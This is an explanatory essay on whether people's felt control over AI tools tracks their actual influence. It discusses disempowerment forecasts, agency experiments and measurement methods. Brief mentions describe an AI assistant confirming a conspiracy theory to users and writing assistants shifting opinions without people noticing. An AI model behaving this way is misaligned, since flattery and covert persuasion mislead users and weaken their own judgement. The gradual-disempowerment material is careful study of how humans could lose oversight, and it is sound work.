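It is hard to tell whether people accept an influence, even by asking them. Williams-Ceci's participants kept their new opinions after hearing about the bias. They may have thought the arguments were sound or assumed that the bias had not affected them. People can also approve of an influence because of the influence itself, as with the users who thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory. Regret is better evidence that someone rejects an influence, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves if the messages end a relationship.

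Recording their own view before they see an AI's suggestion can help people notice its influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33 per cent of the trials where a biased AI disagreed with them, and they could see when they had switched. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

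## Can self-reported control show how much influence people have?

If most people who use AI at work say in a survey that they feel in control of what they produce, that is weak evidence that they still have influence over it, because AI can improve people's results while taking over their decisions, and people tend to report more control when things go well. Their idea of what counts as control may also change as they get used to delegating.

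### How people could lose influence without feeling it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. They think economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will need people less. People will also find these systems harder to steer, since those without wages have less to spend and strikes are less effective when AI can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

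In the milder version of this scenario, people might hardly notice the change. The economy grows, and people live well on investments or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe this prosperity as "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. A citizen of such a country could truthfully say that she votes, shops and lives as she likes.

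Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their human members leave value judgements to the assistant, important work may drift away from human values even though a person approves every piece of it and may well report being in charge.

The scenario is a forecast, and others dispute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if people did lose influence this way, a survey of how much control they felt might not detect it. To track human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They do not propose asking people how much control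 they feel.

### A report that rises while influence falls

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the scores. By this definition, a control rating is a valid measure of influence only if changes in people's influence cause changes in their ratings. A correlation is not enough, because a good tool could give people both more influence and more success, and their ratings would then correlate with influence even if they were judging only by success.

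Even a rating that meets this definition can mislead if something else affects it too. Suppose a worker's influence and success each range from 0 to 100, and her reported control follows this made-up formula:

report = 20 + 0.4 × influence + 0.4 × success

Her company then introduces an AI system that halves her influence but greatly improves her results.

| | Influence | Success | Reported control |
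|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 60 | 50 | 20 + 24 + 20 = 64 |
| After the AI system | 30 | 90 | 20 + 12 + 36 = 68 |
| If success had stayed the same | 30 | 50 | 20 + 12 + 20 = 52 |
| If she only watched | 0 | 90 | 20 + 0 + 36 = 56 |

Her influence falls from 60 to 30, yet she reports slightly more control. The rating still counts as valid under Borsboom's definition, because influence affects it. Researchers who kept success constant would see the rating drop from 64 to 52 and might conclude that it measures influence well. In the company, the rating doesn't show her loss of influence because the AI system changes influence and success together.

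If the company knew the formula and measured her success, it could work out her influence from her report: (68 − 20 − 36) / 0.4 = 30. But to find the formula, it would first have to measure influence in some other way. The formula would also have to stay the same over time, so that a report of 68 meant the same after two years of working with AI as at the start.

### Where reports follow influence

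The evidence for ratings comes mainly from experiments in which each person experiences several levels of control and can notice the differences. In Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator study, people's ratings fell step by step as the simulator took over more of the task. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* reports that people felt more agency when the outcome depended more on what they did.

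People can also distinguish control from performance. *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia*, a study of a movement disorder, compared how much control people felt with how well they thought they had done. In the experimental conditions, healthy participants' ratings of control typically fell further than their ratings of performance, so they were not judging control by results alone.

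Under good conditions, people can detect a very small influence. Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, showed people two moving dots for four seconds at a time. Participants' mouse movements had a slight effect on the path of one dot, and they had to say which. On average, they needed to control only about 2 per cent of a dot's movement to pick it correctly three times out of four. Guessing would be right half the time.

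Participants in this experiment had advantages that people who delegate to AI usually lack. They could move the mouse as they liked, see the effect at once and compare it with a dot that their movements didn't affect. Someone who asks an AI agent to plan a holiday gets one itinerary. She doesn't see the itinerary it would have produced without her instructions, so she can't tell which instructions made a difference.

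### What people get wrong about their own control

Several findings suggest that success raises reports of control, as in the formula. Hidden help made people feel more in control of a dot on a screen, and people overrate a useless action when the result they want is common. Even the spectators in Le and colleagues' experiment claimed some control.

People can also mistake someone else's contribution for their own. *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness* (Veillette, 2025) describes an experiment that used electrical stimulation to move participants' muscles just before they would have moved them themselves. With the right timing, participants often reported that they had caused the movement. The paper also cites an experiment by Lind and colleagues in which people spoke one word but heard themselves say another. They often failed to notice, and when asked to repeat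 what they had said, some repeated the word they had heard.

This could matter for paralysed people who speak through a brain implant, since some of these devices use a language model to fill in what they cannot decode from the brain. Veillette worries that a user might accept a sentence she never intended. A similar problem arises when a writing assistant changes someone's opinion without her noticing, because she can't take into account an influence she is unaware of.

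These experiments show that each kind of error happens, but they don't measure how large the errors are when people work with AI for months. The formula gives success as much weight as influence. If success affected ratings much less in real life, ratings would be a better guide to influence. The errors can also lower ratings. Someone who gives an AI precise instructions and gets a disappointing result may underrate her influence because she judges it by the result.

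### When "a lot of control" comes to mean less

Health researchers have long had trouble with scales that change their meaning. For example, patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes reported a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, use the term "response shift" for cases where a change in people's answers does not fully reflect a change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure.

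One cause is that people adopt a new standard. Someone might rate her back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain she can imagine. After the worse pain of a kidney stone, she might rate the same back pain at 3. People can also change which parts of their lives matter most to them, or what they take a word to mean. A woman disabled in a car crash may come to judge her quality of life more by her friendships and less by how well she can move.

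Something similar could happen with control, though this is a prediction from research on health, not a finding about AI users. An analyst who writes every report herself may take "full control" to mean choosing the argument and the words. After two years of approving AI drafts, she may take it to mean that nothing goes out without her consent. She could rate her control 6 out of 7 both times, even though she now decides much less.

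Patients who adapt may really have a better life than they expected, because quality of life depends partly on what a person values. An analyst's influence on a report, however, depends on whether the report would have been different if she had chosen differently, not on her standards.

Researchers sometimes deal with changing standards by asking people to rate their past again. Vanier and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme designed to make them less so, although interviews suggested it had helped. They had apparently become stricter about what counted as dogmatic. If people rate both their past and present selves afterwards, they can apply the same standard to both. An employer could ask the analyst how much control she has now and how much she had two years ago. But people may misremember the past, especially if they have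 a theory about how they must have changed.

Another method uses fictional examples. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans reported less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing comparable had happened in China.

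Respondents also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. At one extreme was Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win an election and had promised to fix the problem. At the other was Moses, who could not vote and "suffers in silence". Moses has the same amount of say whoever rates him, so differences in his ratings show that people use the scale differently. If a woman gives herself "little say" but gives Moses "some say", she puts herself below him. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents put themselves below Moses. Once King and colleagues ranked respondents relative to the fictional people, the Mexicans ranked as having more say than the Chinese.

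The samples were not nationally representative, and the method assumes that people understand the examples in the same way and judge themselves by the same standard they apply to others. Still, in this case, people's reports of their own influence put two groups in the wrong order.

An employer could adapt the method by asking staff each year to rate how much control three fictional workers have: one who writes her own reports, one who edits AI drafts and one who only approves them. If the third worker's ratings rose over time, staff would be using "a lot of control" to describe less influence than before. But the examples would not correct false beliefs. Someone who hasn't noticed that an AI assistant shaped her argument may still compare herself to the worker who writes her own reports.

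### From one action to a whole life

Surveys often ask whether people feel in control of their lives in general, but the answers are only weakly related to how much control people report feeling over a particular action.

Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum gave participants the Sense of Agency Scale, a questionnaire by Tapal and colleagues about people's general beliefs in their own agency. People who were worse at detecting which dot they influenced agreed slightly more with negative statements, such as that their actions just happen (correlation 0.19). This correlation almost disappeared after the researchers accounted for how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People who could tell when they were likely to be wrong held fewer negative beliefs (−0.24). Neither ability was clearly related to positive beliefs about agency.

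Temporal binding's correlations with both kinds of belief were also weak, between −0.06 and 0.08, though Veillette and colleagues could not rule out correlations of about 0.2. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* likewise reports no significant relation between binding and scores on the scale.

Even people's sense of control over a whole area of life is only weakly related to their general sense of control. In *Patterns of Perceived Control That Buffer Against Cognitive Decline*, general mastery correlated at only 0.14 with the control people felt over their work, 0.20 with control over their finances and 0.23 with control over their health. A correlation of 0.14 means that one measure accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. Someone could therefore notice that she had lost much of her control at work and still give nearly the same answer about her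 life as a whole. However, these correlations compare different people, so they don't directly show how one person's answers would change.

### From personal tasks to public decisions

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what people can achieve together, and individual influence does not add up to collective influence in any simple way. If a candidate wins an election by 1,000 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. Each voter would be right to say that she had no influence over who won, even though the voters together decided it.

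People can be right when they say they control their own decisions, even while people in general are losing influence. A manager may have full control over whether her company delegates decisions to AI. But if AI makes better decisions, companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Each manager can then choose freely for her own company, but none can stop the industry from moving towards AI.

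AI users seem to notice some of this difference. Many of the daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed felt more capable in their own lives, but one of them, a German actor and writer, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about how AI would affect society.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people's sense of collective control changes when they read that AI does some of the government's work. The analysis covered 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three short descriptions, about taxes, welfare benefits and decisions on bail. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also mentioned a risk, either that the government would become dependent on AI, that people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody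 could see how it reached them.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their agreement with two statements about losing control, including "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". Average trust was higher with beneficial AI (3.71) than with human officials (3.21), but so was the feeling of losing control, which rose from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description mentioned a risk, the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials.

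So a successful government did not make people feel more in control, which seems to contradict the formula. But the participants had done nothing to bring about the success, so they had less reason to take credit for it than a worker whose own reports improve. The descriptions of beneficial AI also combined AI with better results. The better results might have made people feel more in control while the mention of AI reduced that feeling by more. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a description in which human officials achieved the same improvements.

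Participants had the same actual influence over the British government whichever description they read. Yet 45 per cent felt a loss of control after reading about human officials, compared with 82 per cent after reading about dependence on AI. If they were reporting their current influence, most of this difference is an error. They may instead have been judging the arrangement they had just read about, in which case their answers were reasonable.

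Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains win support for AI in government and people recognise the drawbacks only later. Their results suggest that people can feel a loss of collective control once someone points it out. However, the participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each description, whereas someone who gets her tax refund unusually fast may never learn that an AI system processed it.

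### What the reports are good for

How much control people feel they have matters even if it is a poor measure of their influence. In *Daily association between perceived control and resolution of daily stressors strengthens*, people reported over eight days how much control they had over each source of stress, such as an argument or a problem at work. The more control they felt over a problem, the more likely it was to be resolved. Feeling in control may have helped them deal with the problem, or solving it may have made them feel in control. Either way, there is good reason to ask people about their sense of control when studying how they cope with their work.

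Researchers can also use self-reports to compare how much influence people have with two versions of the same tool, as long as each person tries both versions, the results are equally good, and the question is about a particular decision. The experiments with visible automation come closest to meeting these conditions.

A drop in reported control can be more informative than a rise. Suppose the report of the worker in the example falls from 68 to 60 while her success stays at 90. If the formula still holds, her influence must have fallen from 30 to 10. A real worker's report may fall only because she read an alarming article about AI, as Wuttke's results suggest, so a drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how much influence she lost.

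Complaints about particular events can be useful for the same reason. Some governments have passed laws to protect the autonomy of people who use brain–machine interfaces, and Veillette argues that officials can enforce such laws only if users notice and report violations. A user who says "I didn't mean that" gives the maker of her device something specific to check. But if nobody complains, the device may be working well, or its users may not have noticed that it is producing words they didn't intend.

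## How can reported control be checked against actual influence?

To check a person's rating of their own control, researchers must separately measure the person's actual influence. They can change people's instructions and watch the outcome, calculate how much information passes from the instructions to the outcome, test whether people can pick out what they control, or count how often people overrule the machine. Changing the instructions gives the clearest answer but is usually the most expensive method.

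### Changing the instruction

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an AI agent to favour local suppliers, and it picks a local one 70 per cent of the time. She may feel that it does as she says, but it might have picked local suppliers nearly as often without the instruction. Her company could test this by withholding the instruction on randomly chosen orders. If the agent then picks a local supplier 55 per cent of the time, the contingency (ΔP) is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Random selection matters because the two sets of orders should then be similar apart from the instruction. If a dispatcher adjusts only risky routes, the adjusted routes already differ from the rest.

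The result also depends on what replaces the instruction. If the company told the agent to favour foreign suppliers instead, and it then picked a local one 20 per cent of the time, ΔP would be 0.50. Both figures are correct, because the manager's instruction has little effect compared with no instruction but a large effect compared with the opposite one. A question about her control should therefore specify the alternative.

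Withholding real instructions could do harm. If the agent is software, the company can avoid this by running it twice from the same starting point, once with the manager's instruction and once with the alternative, and carrying out only the first result. If the agent can spend money or send emails, the second copy has to work in a test environment. One pair of runs would show little, because an agent can respond differently to the same instruction. Even with 100 runs for each instruction, the difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Reruns also test only the opening instruction, since nobody can reproduce the comments the manager would have made along the way.

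The test should continue until the task is finished. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that after a user decides, the assistant's response can determine whether and how the action happens.

An instruction can also change the outcome without bringing it closer to what the person wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), AI systems that relied on people's written prompts matched those people's choices less well than systems that used data. People's prompts averaged 239 characters, and AI-generated prompts averaging 1,546 characters essentially closed the gap. The paper attributes most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words.

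### How much of an instruction gets through?

ΔP compares two instructions, but people may give an agent dozens of different ones. Mutual information can cover them all. It is the average amount, in bits, that the outcome reveals about the instruction:

mutual information = sum over all pairs of: p(instruction and outcome) × log₂ [p(outcome given instruction) / p(outcome)]

Suppose the manager is equally likely to ask for the cheapest supplier or the fastest, and the agent follows her 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the other one. Each supplier wins half the time overall, so the mutual information is:

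0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

| How often the agent follows the instruction | ΔP | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 bits |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.53 bits |

When the agent follows her 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, ΔP falls to a quarter of its value, but the information falls to about an eighteenth, so a modest influence can look like almost none in bits. A bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that an agent that usually does the opposite of what she asks transmits as much information as one that usually obeys.

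In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring an agent's potential control over its surroundings as the highest mutual information that any mix of its actions could produce. If the manager asks for the cheapest supplier 95 per cent of the time, the mutual information drops to 0.12 bits, because the outcome is already mostly predictable. Her empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because she could ask for the other supplier more often.

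Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which of two things influences the other. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) describes a model in which the mutual information between user and machine rose when the user depended more on the machine. High mutual information in ordinary chat logs could therefore come from the user following the AI's suggestions. Choosing the user's instructions at random rules this out, because the AI could not have influenced them.

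Empowerment counts only effects that the person or animal can perceive. The manager would have no empowerment over orders she never hears about, even if they matched her instructions perfectly.

### Applying these measures to people who use AI

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three steps to reach one of four possible goals. One assistant blocks all her goals but gives her seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. Another freezes the switches but lets her reach any goal. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and 3.7 bits with the second.

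Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a measure that a company could calculate from its logs, using how often people get the outcome they wanted and how many of the possible goals an average outcome satisfies. Suppose customers of an AI travel agent have four equally common goals, and 85 per cent get what they want. If an average trip satisfies only one of the four goals, a trip chosen without regard to the customer would succeed 25 per cent of the time. By the formula, the trips then reveal at least 1.15 bits about customers' goals. If an average trip satisfies three of the four, a trip chosen that way would succeed 75 per cent of the time, and the minimum is only 0.04 bits.

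Customers are equally successful in both cases, so this measure could help separate success from influence. But it gives only a minimum, and someone has to record each customer's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested their theory in simulated environments, not on real users.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, did analyse real conversations. They calculate how improbable a text is according to a language model, first without the user's prompt and then with it:

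human contribution = (bits without the prompt − bits with the prompt) / bits without the prompt

If a text takes 1,000 bits to encode without the prompt and 400 with it, the user's measured contribution is 60 per cent. In two examples from chat logs, the measure gave 93 per cent for an editing request and 16 per cent for a piece of creative writing. When Xie and colleagues compared pairs of texts with clearly different scores, human judges agreed with the measure in 96 per cent of pairs about which text contained more human contribution.

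However, the number of bits is a poor measure of importance. Changing "for" to "against" in a prompt may reverse an entire essay, but if the two words were equally likely, the choice carries only one bit. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contribute by selecting and editing the output, and they warn against equating their measure with creativity.

### Picking out what one controls

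Control-detection tasks test whether people can perceive their influence. In Wen and Haggard's version, people identify which of two moving objects they are affecting, as Veillette's participants did with two dots. One object always responds, so a general tendency to claim control does not help people choose correctly.

If researchers ask about a single object instead, they need signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from this readiness. They compare how often people claim control when they have it (the hit rate) with how often they claim it when they don't (the false-alarm rate):

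sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A negative bias means that the person readily claims control. Two people can be equally good at detecting control but differ in bias:

| | Claims control when she has it | Claims control when she doesn't | d′ | c |
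|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager person | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Cautious person | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

If both have control half the time, the eager person will claim it on 65 per cent of occasions and the cautious one on 35 per cent. A survey would wrongly suggest that their influence differs.

In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, 48 people made circular hand movements while they watched a cursor. The cursor followed their hand on half the trials and replayed an earlier movement on the others. They claimed control on 88 per cent of the trials where they had it and 36 per cent of the trials where they didn't, with an average d′ of 1.24 and an average bias of −0.71. Chance resemblances between the replayed movements and their own may explain part of this bias, since simulated participants who relied only on such resemblances had a bias of −0.22.

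The rate of false claims depends heavily on the task. In Veillette's muscle-stimulation experiment, participants claimed about half of the stimulated movements as their own because the computer adjusted the timing to produce that rate.

People may also miss a gradual loss of control. Wen, Shimazaki and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical Perception of Control*, found that 20 participants were better at detecting a 20 per cent change in control when it crossed the boundary between feeling in control and not. If this applies to delegated work, someone who hands over a little more each month might not notice the loss until she crosses that boundary.

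Personality questionnaires cannot replace such tests. Dewey and Mueller (2019), in *Individual Differences in Sensitivity to Visuomotor Discrepancies*, found no significant correlation between traits such as impulsiveness and how quickly people noticed that a cursor had stopped responding.

### Do people know when they are right?

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each judgement. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, had 40 people swing a lever to throw a virtual ball at a target. They threw twice on each trial, and the screen showed one throw accurately and altered either the lever's position or the ball's path in the other. Participants chose the throw they had felt more in control of and rated their confidence. The computer adjusted the size of the alteration so that they chose the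 accurately shown throw about 71 per cent of the time.

Participants' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. On a scale where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind a choice, they averaged 0.84 for the lever and 0.82 for the ball. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated across people (0.06), so someone who knew when she was right about her movement did not necessarily know when she was right about its effect.

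Charalampaki and colleagues did not choose their sample size to test this correlation, and the true value could be as high as about 0.36. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who judges their control over a ball or a dot well will judge their influence over an AI agent equally well. A more relevant test would show the manager two orders, one based on her instruction and one on the alternative, and ask which was hers.

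### Overrides, edits and approvals

Many companies could start with records they already keep of how often staff overrule, edit or approve what an AI system does, but these records are hard to interpret. If the manager approves 98 per cent of the agent's orders, she may be approving them without reading them, or the agent may be following her instructions so well that she rarely needs to object. She could also have influence without ever using her veto, if the agent avoids orders it predicts she would reject.

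Users can accept a higher percentage of an assistant's suggestions but fewer suggestions in total. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) compared two coding assistants in a study with 18 people. Users accepted 8.1 per cent of suggestions from an assistant trained to increase their empowerment and 6.2 per cent from an ordinary one. But the first made about 208 suggestions per user and the second about 333, so each user accepted roughly 17 and 21 respectively. Most users preferred the first assistant, but neither acceptance nor preference measures how much influence they had over the finished code.

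Records of accepted text also don't show how the AI influences what people write themselves. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), topics that the AI suggested more often appeared more often in the text people wrote on their own. This correlation doesn't establish that the AI influenced the writers, since it may have picked up topics from them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's texts were closer to the AI's in wording, structure and sentiment when they had AI suggestions than when they didn't, especially if the AI offered a complete answer instead of an outline.

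A drop in the number of overrides may be a sign that influence is shifting to the AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. A company could check for this by occasionally giving staff an order that contradicts their instructions and seeing whether they object before anyone carries it out.

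### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | What it misses | Use across an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing instructions | High, with many runs and a safe test environment | Influence over anything the test doesn't vary | Possible if branches or teams can receive different instructions |
| Information measures | Low to calculate, but they need many well-labelled cases | Whether people got what they wanted, and how much it mattered | Possible with pooled logs |
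| Control detection | Moderate, with many judgements from each person | Influence people can't perceive | Poor, because it tests individuals |
| Overrides, edits and approvals | Low | Influence before the decision, and careless approval | Easy to add up, but hard to interpret |

Adding up users' results would also miss how their assistants affect other people. An assistant that reserves scarce meeting rooms for one manager may leave her colleagues with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one user while a bystander pursued other goals nearby. They measured the bystander's loss of influence as the drop in how much information the bystander's actions carried about later events, compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of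 environments, depending on the conditions.

To test an institution's influence, researchers would have to vary one of its decisions. For example, a bank could introduce a new lending policy at randomly chosen branches and see whether the AI system there approves different loans. That would show whether the policy affects which loans are approved, but not whose views shaped the policy.

### A study that would collect both

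One experiment could test whether control ratings follow influence or success. Participants would order supplies through an AI agent, and a random draw would decide whether they should tell it to pick the cheapest supplier or the fastest. One version of the agent would follow the instruction 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Separately, either 80 or 40 per cent of orders would earn a bonus, whichever supplier the agent picked. Each participant would place 20 orders under each of the four combinations, in random order.

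After each block of 20 tasks, participants would rate how much their instructions had determined the agent's choice of supplier. They could also rate their sense of ownership of the result. A separate agency rating would probably add little, because agency and control ratings correlated at about 0.85 in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, compared with 0.6 for agency and ownership.

Ratings depend on influence if they are higher with the more obedient agent when the bonuses are the same, and on success if they are higher with more frequent bonuses when obedience is the same. The researchers could then compare the sizes of the two effects to estimate how much results would have to improve to hide a given loss of influence.

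Participants would also see pairs of orders, pick the one based on their own instruction, and rate their confidence. This would show whether people who misjudge their control fail to perceive their influence or are eager to claim it. In a final block, participants could overrule the agent, and the researchers would count how often they did so after it had ignored their instructions.

To calculate mutual information, the researchers would have to pool data across participants or run the agent hundreds more times without a participant, because one person's 20 tasks are too few. Even if the person had no influence, an estimate from 20 tasks would average about 0.04 bits, which is more than the 0.03 bits that the less obedient agent actually transmits.

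The experiment would last perhaps an hour, but people's reliance on an agent may change over months. A company that wanted to use the ratings would therefore need to repeat the test with its own staff and agent, first when the staff start working with the agent and again after they have got used to it.
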